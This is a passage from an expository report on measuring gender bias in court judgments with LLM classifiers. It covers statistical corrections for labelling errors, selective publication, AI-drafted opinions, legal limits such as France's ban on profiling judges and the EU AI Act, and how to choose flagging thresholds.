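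To compare groups, the auditor needs a sample from each. With 200 labels for mothers and 200 for fathers, DSL would estimate the gap to within about 4.6 points, not quite precisely enough to rule out the false gap of 4.5. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 1,060 labels per group with DSL and 1,730 without the tool. A classifier that is 91% accurate therefore reduces the reading by about 39%.

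A tool's errors are harder to measure when the kind of bias is rare. In the American death-penalty transcripts, the most common theme made up about 0.3% of the text, so 1,000 sentences chosen at random would contain about three examples. Experts could read more of the flagged sentences to measure false alarms, but they would have to read a great many unflagged ones to learn how much the tool missed.

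Egami and colleagues tested their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), on 18 data sets. In one, an LLM labelled misinformation with about 78% accuracy, and the misinformation rate estimated from its uncorrected labels was off by 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval contained the true rate in fewer than 1% of trials. With 100 expert labels, DSL's interval contained it in 96% of trials, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On toxic language, which the LLM labelled with 57% accuracy, the typical errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points, so adding the LLM's labels barely reduced the error.

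Baumann and colleagues were less favourable to such corrections. In their tests, DSL and a related method greatly reduced false discoveries, but increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Without correction, false differences appeared in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed, even when some human labels were mixed in. With 100 human labels, the related method brought this down to the expected 5%. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no LLM gave the lowest rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%.

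The comparison is probably biased slightly in favour of the human labels. The right answer in each test came from the human labels for the complete data set, and some data sets had fewer than 2,000 texts. In those, a sample of 1,000 contained more than half of the labels that defined the right answer. Still, an auditor who can afford 1,000 expert labels should first check whether those labels are enough to answer the question without a tool.

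In the study of values, prediction-powered inference worked well once each language had enough labelled documents. With about 58 per language, it detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for the classifier's uncorrected counts. With about 22, it detected 60%, and with about six, it did worse than the uncorrected counts.

### Corrections that need fewer expert labels, or none

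Sometimes auditors know a tool's error rates only from an outside sample. For example, a ministry might release the rates but not the judgments behind them. Christensen and colleagues developed a method for this situation. It applies to regressions in which the label is an explanatory variable, such as a study of whether biased language goes with shorter prison sentences.

Their method is a form of bootstrapping: it creates many artificial data sets from the real one to see how an estimate behaves. For each judgment, the program draws an artificial "true" label and an artificial tool label, which disagree as often as the real tool makes mistakes. It generates a sentence length from the "true" label and the original estimate, then runs the regression using the artificial tool labels. The result typically differs from the original estimate, and the average difference across the data sets shows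 how biased that estimate is.

The auditor needs only the shares of false positives and false negatives and the size of the sample they came from. That sample can be much smaller than the collection, although for a million judgments it should contain well over a thousand. But the auditor must assume that the errors are largely unrelated to the other variables in the regression. In the example of mothers and fathers, this assumption fails if the regression includes the parent's gender, because false positives are twice as common for mothers. The method is therefore a poor choice for the comparison that most auditors want to make.

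In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) use no expert labels. They combine the labels of at least three tools, none of which has to be accurate, and estimate each tool's error rates from how often the tools agree.

Suppose, for simplicity, that several tools are equally accurate, make both kinds of mistake equally often, and make their mistakes independently. If each is right 90% of the time, two of them will agree 82% of the time, because both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. An auditor who observes 82% agreement can therefore work backwards to 90% accuracy without knowing any of the true labels. With three or more tools, the method can also estimate each tool's sensitivity and specificity separately, and allow these to differ between texts about mothers and texts about fathers.

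It then converts each tool's label into a number that equals the true label on average:

(label − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the tool in the example, a flagged judgment about a mother counts as 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, and an unflagged one as −0.1 / 0.7, or about −0.14. The average of these numbers over all the judgments is 10%. Egami and Shin combine the numbers from several tools so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates affect the result less.

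The method is reliable only if the tools make their mistakes independently, after accounting for the true label and measured features of the text, such as its length or difficulty. If three LLMs all mistook quoted insults for the judge's own words in the same 10% of judgments and were otherwise always right, they would agree every time, and the method would estimate their error rate as zero.

LLMs often learn from similar texts, and Egami and Shin cite studies showing that the models' errors are correlated. They suggest using different families of models, varying the prompts, and using more than three tools so that the auditor can test the assumption that the tools' errors are independent. These steps make the method more credible, and the method requires only computing time. But a sample of expert labels is still a safer basis for an accusation against a court.

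### When the experts are biased

DSL and prediction-powered inference correct a tool's results towards what the experts would have said. If the experts consistently make the same mistake, the correction will reproduce it.

Suppose again that 10% of judgments about each group are truly biased. The experts recognise 90% of these, but they also wrongly mark as biased 8% of the clean judgments about mothers and 3% of the clean ones about fathers. They therefore mark 16.2% of all judgments about mothers and 11.7% of those about fathers. A tool corrected perfectly to match the experts' labels would give the same figures, with a false gap of 4.5 points, as large as the one the uncorrected tool produced at the start. A larger sample of labels from the same experts would make the auditor more confident in this gap without reducing it.

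In the study of values, a different team labelled the texts in each language. Some teams found a value in 30% of sentences, and one found a value in 86%. Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that their corrections restored the teams' labelling habits along with any real differences between the texts. Part of the rise in detected differences, from 49% to 86%, may therefore come from reproducing those habits more accurately.

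Combining several LLMs does not avoid this problem. This method estimates the hidden category that best explains the models' labels, so if those labels all reflect the same mistaken definition of bias, the estimate will too.

To show how much disagreement among experts matters, an auditor can run the correction twice, for example once with labels from domestic abuse specialists and once with labels from sceptical family lawyers. If both results show a gap between mothers and fathers, the finding does not depend on which panel is right. If only one does, it depends on whose definition of bias the auditor adopts.

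### Corrections in the court studies

None of the court studies described so far appears to have published a rate corrected in any of these ways. Several had little need to, because they tested classifiers without using them to estimate how common bias was. The 72.5% figure for English and Welsh family judgments came from human readers.

The Brazilian team of Benatti and colleagues had the kind of sample DSL requires. They chose 160 of their 1,604 domestic-violence decisions at random, so each had about a 10% chance of selection. They could estimate a corrected rate for the whole set without labelling any more decisions if they retrained the classifier for each part of the sample, so that it never scored a decision it had been trained on.

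ViDA's finding that 73% of 249 family judgments contained victim-blaming is not corrected for labelling errors. Hayton and colleagues could not safely correct it with their existing labels, because the readers had seen ViDA's highlights and may have missed some of its errors as a result. A correction would need a random sample of judgments that people had labelled without seeing the highlights.

In the study of Kenyan civil cases, the researchers could check whether their outcome classifier was equally accurate for defendants who shared the judge's gender or ethnicity and for those who did not. This would take a large sample of human labels, because the study's effects are only 4 to 6 percentage points. With 300 labelled outcomes per group and an error rate of around 10%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' error rates would be about 5 points, so the researchers would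 probably need a few thousand.

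## Which records exist and who may analyse them

Even with perfect labels, an audit can describe only the cases on record, and most disputes never reach a judgment. Akand and colleagues note that only about 3% of separated parents in Australia make their parenting arrangements mainly through the courts. Cases that reach judgment are more likely to involve allegations of violence, or a parent who wants to move far away. Most American cases also settle or otherwise end without a published opinion, according to *Judge AI* (2026), an experiment that gave an LLM the same cases as human judges.

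A judge's reputation can affect which cases are missing from the published record. If lawyers in one town expect a judge to disbelieve women who report violence, they may advise those women to settle. The record would then contain few of the cases that would show the prejudice.

### Family judgments in England and Wales

In 2021 Sir Andrew McFarlane, then the most senior family judge in England and Wales, asked judges to publish 10% of their judgments each year. Publication had fallen sharply in the five years before 2020. Hayton and colleagues found no official figures on how many judgments were published after his request. They cite a 2023 estimate by The Transparency Project that the rate was far below 10%, and later research that found an increase from 2023.

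A parent can ask for a transcript of a hearing, but a judge has to approve the request and the wait can be long. A Guardian report, reposted as Practice Source's *UK*, gives the price as between 80p and £1.91 per folio of 72 words. At 150 words a minute, five hours of speech would fill 625 folios and cost about £500 to £1,200. The company herEthical AI was raising money from the public to buy transcripts, which would show how judges treat witnesses. Judgments seldom record this. If the transcripts came mainly from women who had sought the company's help, they would over-represent hearings that went badly.

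Parents also cannot publish what they obtain. Section 12(1)(a) of the Administration of Justice Act 1960 makes it a contempt of court to publish information about private proceedings under the Children Act 1989. Sir James Munby, McFarlane's predecessor, wrote in 2021 that in some cases "the only person being protected by section 12 is the judge". Hayton and colleagues want Parliament to repeal section 12. Repeal alone would allow some children to be identified, because the separate ban on identifying a child normally lapses when the case ends.

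Court rules also allow disclosure to research projects that the government or the senior family judge has approved. Researchers with this access can learn much more than they could from published judgments. In a 2025 report for the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's office, Burton and Hunter examined case files and found domestic abuse in 87% of them. The drawback is that critics of the courts need permission from the government or a judge.

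### How selective publication changes the measured rate

Suppose that 10% of a court's judgments contain biased language. If the court publishes biased and unbiased judgments equally often, the published rate will also be 10%. Otherwise it depends on *r*, the chance that the court publishes a biased judgment divided by the chance that it publishes an unbiased one. For a true rate *b*:

published rate = *rb* / (*rb* + 1 − *b*)

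| Chance of publishing a biased judgment, relative to an unbiased one | Published rate when the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|
| A quarter as high | 2.7% |
| Half as high | 5.3% |
| The same | 10% |
| Twice as high | 18.2% |
| Four times as high | 30.8% |

Judges who choose which of their judgments to publish may hold back embarrassing ones, which would push *r* below 1. Appeals push *r* above 1, because a parent is more likely to appeal when the judge has said something outrageous.

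Published judgments understate the number of biased judgments, since nobody can count the hidden ones, but the true share could be higher or lower than the share among published judgments. Campaigners often argue that published judgments must understate the problem because so many others remain hidden. Hayton and colleagues also consider an underestimate likely, although their findings come largely from appeals. Their figure of 72.5% would correspond to a true share of about 57% if *r* were 2, and about 84% if *r* were one half. Nobody has measured *r* for the family courts.

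A change in which judgments a court publishes can also look like a change in its judges' language. Suppose a court publishes 50 judgments in one year, mostly after appeals, and 15 of them contain biased language. The next year it publishes a similar 50 and adds 150 ordinary judgments, 15 of which contain biased language. The measured rate falls from 30% to 15%, although the judges use biased language as often as before. Because publication in England and Wales has increased since 2023, auditors should compare similar kinds of judgments from each year.

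Hayton and colleagues propose that family judges publish a random 20% of their judgments each month. Random selection matters more than the percentage. With 1,000 randomly chosen judgments, an auditor could estimate a national rate to within about three percentage points, however many judgments the courts produced. A larger share would help mainly with comparisons between courts. Somebody other than the judge should select the judgments after they are written, and the court should report how many selected judgments it withheld and why.

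As with human-rights reports, an LLM may also draw on what it learned in training about a published case, including its outcome, as *Judge AI* points out. Testing the LLM on recent or unpublished judgments would avoid this.

### Drivers whom the police never stopped

Police records have a similar gap because they omit people whom officers saw but did not stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) showed in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that this omission can hide discrimination even in what officers do after a stop.

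In this invented example, officers stop every driver they see committing a serious offence, but they stop only Black drivers for minor ones.

| | Black drivers | White drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers whom officers see | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for serious offences | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 24 | 20 |
| Stops for minor offences | 300 | 0 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 12 | 0 |
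| Force per stop | 9% | 20% |
| Force per driver seen | 3.6% | 2% |

Officers use force more often against Black drivers than against white drivers who commit the same serious offences, and they also use it against Black drivers whom they would have ignored if they were white. Yet the police records would suggest that officers treat Black drivers more gently, since they use force in 9% of stops of Black drivers and 20% of stops of white drivers. Knox and colleagues reanalysed published findings and concluded that the usual methods can severely underestimate racial bias or miss it entirely.

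Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) gave a more hopeful answer in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. Researchers can still tell whether a later decision, such as a prosecutor's decision to charge someone, was itself discriminatory if they have the relevant facts that the prosecutor had. In the example, comparing only the serious stops would reveal the difference between 24% and 20%. But this works only if the records describe the offences accurately, and the officers under audit usually write them.

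The same problem affects the Oakland study of officers' language. If officers stopped Black drivers for more trivial reasons and spoke more politely in trivial stops, the average gap in respect would be too small. Voigt and colleagues partly addressed this by accounting for the severity of the offence in most of the stops.

### Whose words are in a judgment?

A judgment may contain a lot of text that the judge did not write. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a 368-paragraph trial judgment in which the judge had copied 321 paragraphs almost word for word from the plaintiffs' submissions. The Court held that copying alone did not show that the judge had failed to decide the case impartially. A classifier run on that judgment would mostly have measured the style of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

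Court filings increasingly contain text written by AI. In a random sample of 1,600 American federal complaints from 2019 to 2026, *Pro Se Automation* found that the share flagged by a detector rose from almost zero to more than 18%. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. A judge who doesn't use an LLM may therefore still copy LLM-written sentences from a party's filing.

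Law clerks have long drafted opinions for American judges. The law professor Lawrence Lessig points out in *Against AI-shaming* (quoted in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, Willison, 2026) that important people have always had others write for them, and that everyone has learned to ignore it. He asks why ordinary people should be shamed for using AI when the powerful are not shamed for using staff. In *Against AI-Shaming v2*, published on 4 December and subtitled "the rise of AI written judicial opinions", Lessig (2026) turned to the courts.

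In Reason's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr distinguishes judicial opinions from scholarship. He describes an opinion as an exercise of formal government power, and the single judge's signature on it as "just a convention". The distinction is useful to an auditor because a court is responsible for a judgment that relies on a stereotype about women, whoever wrote the sentence. The text is therefore good evidence about the court, but much weaker evidence about what the judge who signed it thinks of women.

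### How far judges use AI to write

The best figures on American judges' use of AI come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 replies. More than 60% of those who replied had used AI in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used it weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research.

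Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* reports that only 1.8% of the judges who replied used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and 2.7% used it to edit them. About 110 judges replied, so 1.8% is two judges, and the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6.4% even if those who replied were typical. Judges who use AI for drafting may also have preferred not to answer. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey provides little evidence about appeals courts, whose opinions researchers have most often searched for bias.

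Judges may not always know what their staff do. ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* reports that two federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, withdrew opinions after litigants pointed out errors. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), the judges attributed the errors, including invented cases and quotations, to a clerk and an intern using AI. Anyone who analysed these opinions to study the judges' language would have been studying text from a chatbot.

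Court policies differ in what they allow:

- After his error, Neals banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers. Jaitley and colleagues found that 20.4% of judges formally prohibited its use in chambers, about a third permitted it and 24.1% had no official policy.
- The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 allows judges to use and experiment with AI but holds them accountable for the results, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. The courts declined to release the text.
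- Quebec's courts let judges use AI to correct, rephrase or translate their own text, but forbid its use for drafting reasons or assessing credibility, as Lee (2026) explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*.
- A New York bill would prohibit judges from citing fabricated legal authority, according to Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Despite the headline, a ban on fabricated authority would not stop a judge from using AI to write an accurate opinion.

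Quebec's rule sensibly protects the parties, but it leaves a problem for text audits. A judge might disbelieve a mother because he thinks she is "neurotic", write that down, and then ask an LLM to improve the tone. The reasoning would still be his, but the LLM could remove the word a classifier needs to detect the bias.

Such editing could be mistaken for reform. Suppose that 20% of a court's judgments contain biased wording, and half the judges start using a tool that removes it from 60% of their biased judgments. The measured rate would fall to 14% even if the judges decided cases as before. AI could also add stereotypes, or make judges' styles so similar that measures such as gender slant no longer distinguish between them. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, instead expects opinions to become livelier and more diverse in style, though less deliberative.

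An auditor could estimate how much AI text a court produces by running a detector on its judgments. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran one on about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources, none of them courts. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021, before LLMs were in wide use. By 2026 it flagged an average of 5% of the text from the American sources and 7% from the Chinese ones, and four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The 2021 result suggests that the detector seldom mistakes official prose for AI writing. But paraphrasing can fool detectors, and Atkinson and O'Bryan advise against confident claims about single documents. For studying individual judges' own language, judgments from before late 2022 are safer because they predate the wide use of LLMs.

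### France's ban on profiling judges

France restricts how people may use public court judgments. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty published comparisons of how named French administrative judges ruled in deportation cases. A law of March 2019 made it a crime to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

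The Constitutional Council upheld the ban. It reasoned that profiling could put pressure on judges or lead litigants to choose their court strategically, and that either could damage the working of justice. It also found that the ban did not discriminate between litigants or deny them a fair procedure.

French courts have since put large numbers of judgments online under this rule. The law requires them to remove the names of parties and other private individuals, but judges' names stay unless publishing them would threaten someone's safety or privacy. A reader can learn who decided a case, but may not use the name to compare that judge with others. No conviction appears to have tested the ban's limits. The wording is not limited to software, although the Council described the danger as profiling through the processing of personal data. It is therefore unclear whether a lawyer who reads a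 judge's last twenty rulings and writes up the pattern commits an offence.

A study of how common biased language is across a whole court would not need judges' names, so the French ban should not affect it. The American study of gender slant grouped opinions by judge and compared the judges' votes, which the French law forbids. Replacing names with codes might solve the problem if the courts did it before releasing the data, since a researcher who assigned the codes would have to use the names first.

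There are good reasons to protect judges from this kind of analysis. French panels deliberate in secret and publish no dissents, so a ruling may carry the name of a judge who voted against it. Measures of one person's language are also unreliable, since most American circuit judges had written too little for the slant study to score them. A judge who knows a website ranks her by how often she grants asylum may rule with the ranking in mind, and a false accusation of prejudice can expose her to threats.

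The case for scrutiny is that judges hold public power over people who usually cannot choose their judge. Only comparing judges can reveal differences like those between American asylum judges, whose grant rates TRAC publishes by name. The French ban also does little to limit what experienced lawyers know from memory. Lawyers at a large firm know which local judges are strict, while someone without a lawyer has to rely on published information.

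After *JH v MF*, the people who wrote the open letter wanted a review of that judge's other cases. A complete ban on analysing named judges' practices would prevent such a review. A court could meet much of the concern on both sides by giving independent researchers data that identifies judges only by code, letting them publish how widely results vary between judges, and having a disciplinary body look up the judges with the most extreme results. This would protect judges from public rankings based on weak measures, but it would work only if the disciplinary body acted on what it received.

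### Privacy in cases about violence and children

An audit may pose the greatest risk to the families described in the judgments. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information about health, sex life and ethnic origin, and restricts the use of data about criminal convictions. A single judgment on domestic violence may contain all of these. Researchers can rely on exceptions for scientific work, but they must use safeguards, such as collecting only the data they need and replacing names where possible.

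A judgment being online does not mean that researchers may republish it. Benatti and colleagues point out that courts sometimes fail to anonymise sensitive documents properly, and that well-meaning researchers can be liable for spreading them. Removing names may not be enough, because a small town, an unusual injury and the ages of three children can together identify a family to a violent former partner. Researchers who send such text to a company's LLM also disclose it to that company, and need a legal basis for doing so.

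Benatti and colleagues therefore release their Brazilian data on request to people who sign an agreement about how they will use it. Their code and methods are open to everyone. This is a reasonable compromise, since other researchers can check the labels without the judgments circulating freely. It would be better if an independent archive handled the requests, because researchers might hesitate to give their data to someone who wants to prove them wrong.

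### How the EU AI Act treats these tools

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI outright and places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI meant to be used by or on behalf of a judicial authority to help it research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The developers must manage risks, document the system, and design it for accuracy and human oversight.

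A classifier that a university or campaign group uses to study finished judgments does not fit this description, because it does not help a court decide anything. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A campaign group might not qualify for that exemption, but it would not need it, since its use is not on the high-risk list. Data-protection law would still apply to both the university and the campaign group.

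The classification depends on the intended use, so the same program can fall into different categories. If a court bought a stereotype detector to check how a judge had weighed the evidence in a draft judgment, the detector could count as high-risk because it would be assisting with a live case. The Act also covers AI that monitors and evaluates people at work. Software that scores police officers from their body-camera footage would probably be covered in Europe. A tool that a justice ministry used to decide which judges to promote might be too, although it is less clear whether the Act's employment rules extend to judges.

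## The dispute over using these tools for diagnosis

The EU AI Act leaves a university or campaign group largely free to run a classifier over finished judgments, but it does not settle whether anyone should rely on the results. People who disagree about this often have different uses in mind. For example, a result may be a good enough reason to read fifty more judgments but far too weak to justify disciplining a judge.

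### The case for studying courts this way

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe, Solon Barocas and colleagues argue that computing can help with social problems that it cannot solve. One such role is diagnosis, which means measuring a problem and showing how it arises. Building a measure also forces people to define words such as "bias" precisely, and a new technique can draw attention to an old complaint. Benatti and colleagues cite this argument in support of their Brazilian classifier. The English campaign is an example of a technique drawing such attention, since survivors of abuse had complained of victim-blaming in family courts long before software gave newspapers a new reason to report it.

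In *Studying Up* (2020), Chelsea Barabas and colleagues object that risk scores in criminal justice predict the behaviour of defendants and seldom that of the officials with power over them. As a provocation, they built a risk score for judges, which estimated how likely a judge was to set unaffordable bail without due process. They did not want courts to adopt it. Anyone who thinks such scores are too crude for defendants should also hesitate to use them on judges. The stakes are lower for judges, however, because a bad score usually only embarrasses them, while it can keep a defendant in jail.

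*Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect if the law gives investigators the access they need. A person who discriminates may hide the reason or not know it, and nobody can rerun that person's decision with one fact changed. The builders of an algorithm have to specify what it predicts and from which data, and an investigator with access can change one input and see whether the output changes.

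Their argument mainly concerns algorithms that make or guide decisions, such as whom to hire. In a text audit, the auditor uses the algorithm, but a person still makes the decision. The auditor can test whether the classifier would flag the same sentence about a father, but not whether the judge would have written it. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer a published classifier to an unexplained expert opinion, but it does not make the judge's reasoning easier to inspect.

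### Objections and replies

One objection is that measurement becomes a substitute for reform. Hayton and colleagues recount that English family courts have already had plenty of diagnosis. In 2020 a panel for the Ministry of Justice found that victim-blaming and myths about abuse were deeply embedded in cases about children. The government drew up a plan and Parliament passed the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, yet Burton and Hunter found the same concerns in case files and hearings in 2025. It is hard to believe that the problem persisted only because no one had quantified it.

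Hayton and colleagues reply that without numbers, people can dismiss survivors' accounts as anecdotal. The report helped to counter this. One MP told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it showed the problem was not "just imagined and isolated". Measurement can also show whether a reform has worked, but only if somebody repeats it on comparable judgments from before and after the reform.

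Critics may also fear that software gives campaigners more authority than their evidence deserves. Hayton and colleagues described their sample as "limited and selective" and wrote that harmful attitudes "could influence" decisions. Much of this caution soon disappeared. The headline in Today's Family Lawyer, *Gender bias and victim-blaming found in majority of family court judgments*, did not mention that the study covered only published judgments that mentioned abuse. In the same article, Charlotte Proudman, the barrister who founded Right to Equality, said that bias "is shaping decisions that affect children's safety", which the study had not tested. The Equality Party's *Gender Bias in the Family Courts is Failing Women and Children* (2026) referred to "widespread evidence".

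People exaggerate figures from hand-counted studies too, and in this case human readers did the counting. The judiciary is also well placed to respond, because it holds the judgments that outsiders cannot get. If it distrusts a campaign group's figure, it can give an independent team a random sample of judgments and publish a better figure.

The concern about judicial independence is more serious, and it also lies behind the French ban on profiling judges. Judges have to be able to make unpopular rulings, but independence does not protect them from criticism of their published reasons. In 2022 Proudman wrote that a High Court judgment echoed a "boys club attitude", and the barristers' regulator charged her with misconduct. In December 2024 a disciplinary tribunal struck out all five charges, citing her freedom of expression. Its chair rejected the idea that her comments would gravely damage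 the judiciary's reputation, saying the judiciary "is far more robust than that".

The danger to judicial independence depends mostly on who uses the measure. A campaign group can embarrass a judge, but a ministry that controls promotions or budgets can make a judge's career depend on the number. The ministry should therefore face much stricter limits, even if both use the same software.

### Use only with expert review

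Benatti and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that nobody should trust a tool's output until a person, preferably one who knows the field, has assessed it, especially in individual cases. They fear users who skip this step will overestimate or underestimate bias, ignore its other sources, or wrongly accuse particular judges or chambers. They also warn against involving experts only for show.

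Expert review is sensible, but how much it protects depends on whether the experts reject bad flags. The lawyers in the American death-penalty study rejected about half of the model's flags outright, without knowing which labels were the model's. An expert who sees the flag first, has a hundred more to check and shares the developers' definition of bias may approve nearly everything. Anyone who relies on expert review should publish how many flags the experts rejected, and slip in some unflagged passages to see whether the experts treat them differently.

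### Four uses and the evidence they need

| Use | What happens if the tool is wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a whole court | The public gets a false picture and reforms address the wrong problem | A random sample of judgments, labels from experts with no stake in the result, and separate error rates for each group compared |
| Choosing cases for human review | Readers waste time, or biased judgments go unread | Sensitivity on ordinary judgments, and a regular check of unflagged ones |
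| Private feedback to a judge | The judge abandons a sound practice or merely avoids certain words | Passages that experts have confirmed in context, and a trial showing that such feedback improves decisions |
| Supporting a complaint or sanction | A judge suffers an unfair penalty, and others may rule defensively | The full judgment, the hearing record, the judge's reply and a human finding on each passage |

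A tool that raises many false alarms can be good enough for choosing cases to read and useless for supporting a sanction.

Benatti and colleagues are right to fear accusing the wrong people, even when the tool treats everyone alike. If 500 judges each write 40 judgments, none of them biased, and a tool wrongly flags 10% of judgments at random, the average judge will have four flagged judgments. About eight of the 500 will have nine or more by chance. An auditor who published a list of the worst judges would be naming people who are no more biased than their colleagues.

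Once someone has found the passage, a classifier's score adds almost nothing to a complaint. If a judge told a woman that she could not have been raped because she did not fight, the remark is the evidence, and the investigators do not need to know that the classifier gave it a score of 94%.

Published judgments are also a poor source of complaints against judges in England and Wales. The Judicial Conduct Investigations Office deals with judges' personal conduct and cannot investigate or overturn their decisions. Flawed reasoning in a judgment is usually a matter for appeal. The office can consider bullying at a hearing, but most text audits do not include hearings. Hayton and colleagues report that the office received 3,279 complaints in 2024–25, of which 89 (2.7%) led to a sanction. Many complaints may really be about decisions, so the low percentage does not show that the office is too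 lenient. There are also no figures on how many complaints concern bias. Hayton and colleagues want the office to drop its three-month time limit and exclude judges from its investigations. The first change would help people who need months to obtain a transcript. The second would require some other safeguard against political pressure on judges.

### Thresholds and who bears the errors

Somebody has to choose the threshold at which a classifier flags a judgment. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner explained why evidence alone cannot settle this kind of choice. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers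 call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 judgments, and its probabilities are accurate.

| Probability of bias | Judgments | Biased | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 2% | 850 | 17 | 833 |

With a threshold of 80%, the tool flags 50 judgments, 5 of them wrongly, and misses 57 biased ones. With a threshold of 30%, it flags 150 judgments, 65 of them wrongly, and misses 17. Lowering the threshold therefore finds 40 more biased judgments and adds 60 false alarms. This is worthwhile only if missing a biased judgment is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly flagging an unbiased one. In general, the tool should flag a judgment if:

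probability of bias > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A miss harms the people whom the court treated unfairly, because nobody looks at their case again. A false alarm affects different people depending on what the flag triggers. The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which no accuracy score can measure. If the flag triggers a 20-minute reading, the 60 extra false alarms take up 20 hours of the readers' time. If a miss is 20 times as bad as one wasted reading, the threshold should be about 5%. If the flag triggers a disciplinary investigation, as many as 60 judges could face an unfounded one, and families may fear that the court will reopen their cases. If an unfounded investigation is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 90%.

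In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices made during the research itself. In one of her examples, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer in rats disagreed about whether some liver slides showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours better protects the public, while leaving them out better protects industry from unnecessary regulation.

Expert readers of judgments face the same choice with doubtful passages, and it can greatly change the share of judgments they find to contain victim-blaming. Hayton and colleagues counted 530 instances, of which most were subtle and only 32 were obvious. If they had counted only the obvious ones, they would have found victim-blaming in at most 32 of the 91 judgments (35%), rather than in 72.5%. Readers who worry most about courts wrongly disbelieving women have a reason to include the subtle passages,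 while those who worry most about false accusations have a reason to leave them out.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Auditors can partly follow this advice by publishing results at several thresholds, so that a court and a campaign group can each choose its own. But some value judgments remain, because the experts had to decide which doubtful passages to label as biased before the classifier could learn to produce a probability.

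### What institutions have done

Sir Stephen Cobb, McFarlane's successor as the most senior family judge in England and Wales, responded to the June 2026 report in a statement to Today's Family Lawyer. He said domestic abuse cases were a key priority, and that all family judges and magistrates had mandatory training in which abuse was a central theme. He also pointed to a child-focused model in which judges receive information from more professionals, including domestic abuse agencies. The model operates in about a quarter of family courts and is spreading to the rest. In the statement as quoted, he neither accepted nor disputed the report's figures.

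Cobb said that the model was showing positive results. Hayton and colleagues cite research in which people who had used the pilot courts still raised concerns about how judges approached domestic abuse. Researchers could test both views because the model is being rolled out gradually. If the judiciary released a random sample of judgments from before and after each court adopted the model, they could compare the changes in those courts with changes over the same period in courts that had not yet adopted it.

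Courts are adopting AI for their own work on little published evidence. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, identified 45 AI tools in or around the UK justice system. Only seven had a public evaluation, one had an evaluation in progress, and 37 had none. Of the 27 tools in live use, 22 had no public evaluation. The government carried out three of the seven evaluations on its own tools, and a vendor commissioned a fourth.

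Most of these tools transcribe speech, schedule hearings, search documents or give legal information, so the figures are weak evidence about tools for auditing courts. Some developers may also have evaluated their tools privately. Official guidance treats human oversight as the main safeguard, but Sargeant found no UK evaluation that had tested whether that oversight works in practice. This finding still matters for any audit that relies on expert review.

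Brazil formally requires judges to consider gender bias. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against the country in the case of Márcia Barbosa de Souza, a woman killed in 1998. The case file included more than 150 pages of press articles linking her to prostitution and drugs. The CNJ then drew up a protocol for judging with a gender perspective, recommended it in 2022 and made it mandatory in 2023 (Hill and Barbosa, 2026, *O Protocolo para Julgamento com Perspectiva de Gênero*). CNJ's *Portaria Presidência n. 329* (2023) created a committee to monitor the protocol's use and train judges. The agenda of the committee's first meeting included publicising a databank of rulings that apply the protocol (CNJ, 2024, *Ata da 1a reunião do Comitê de Acompanhamento e Capacitação*).

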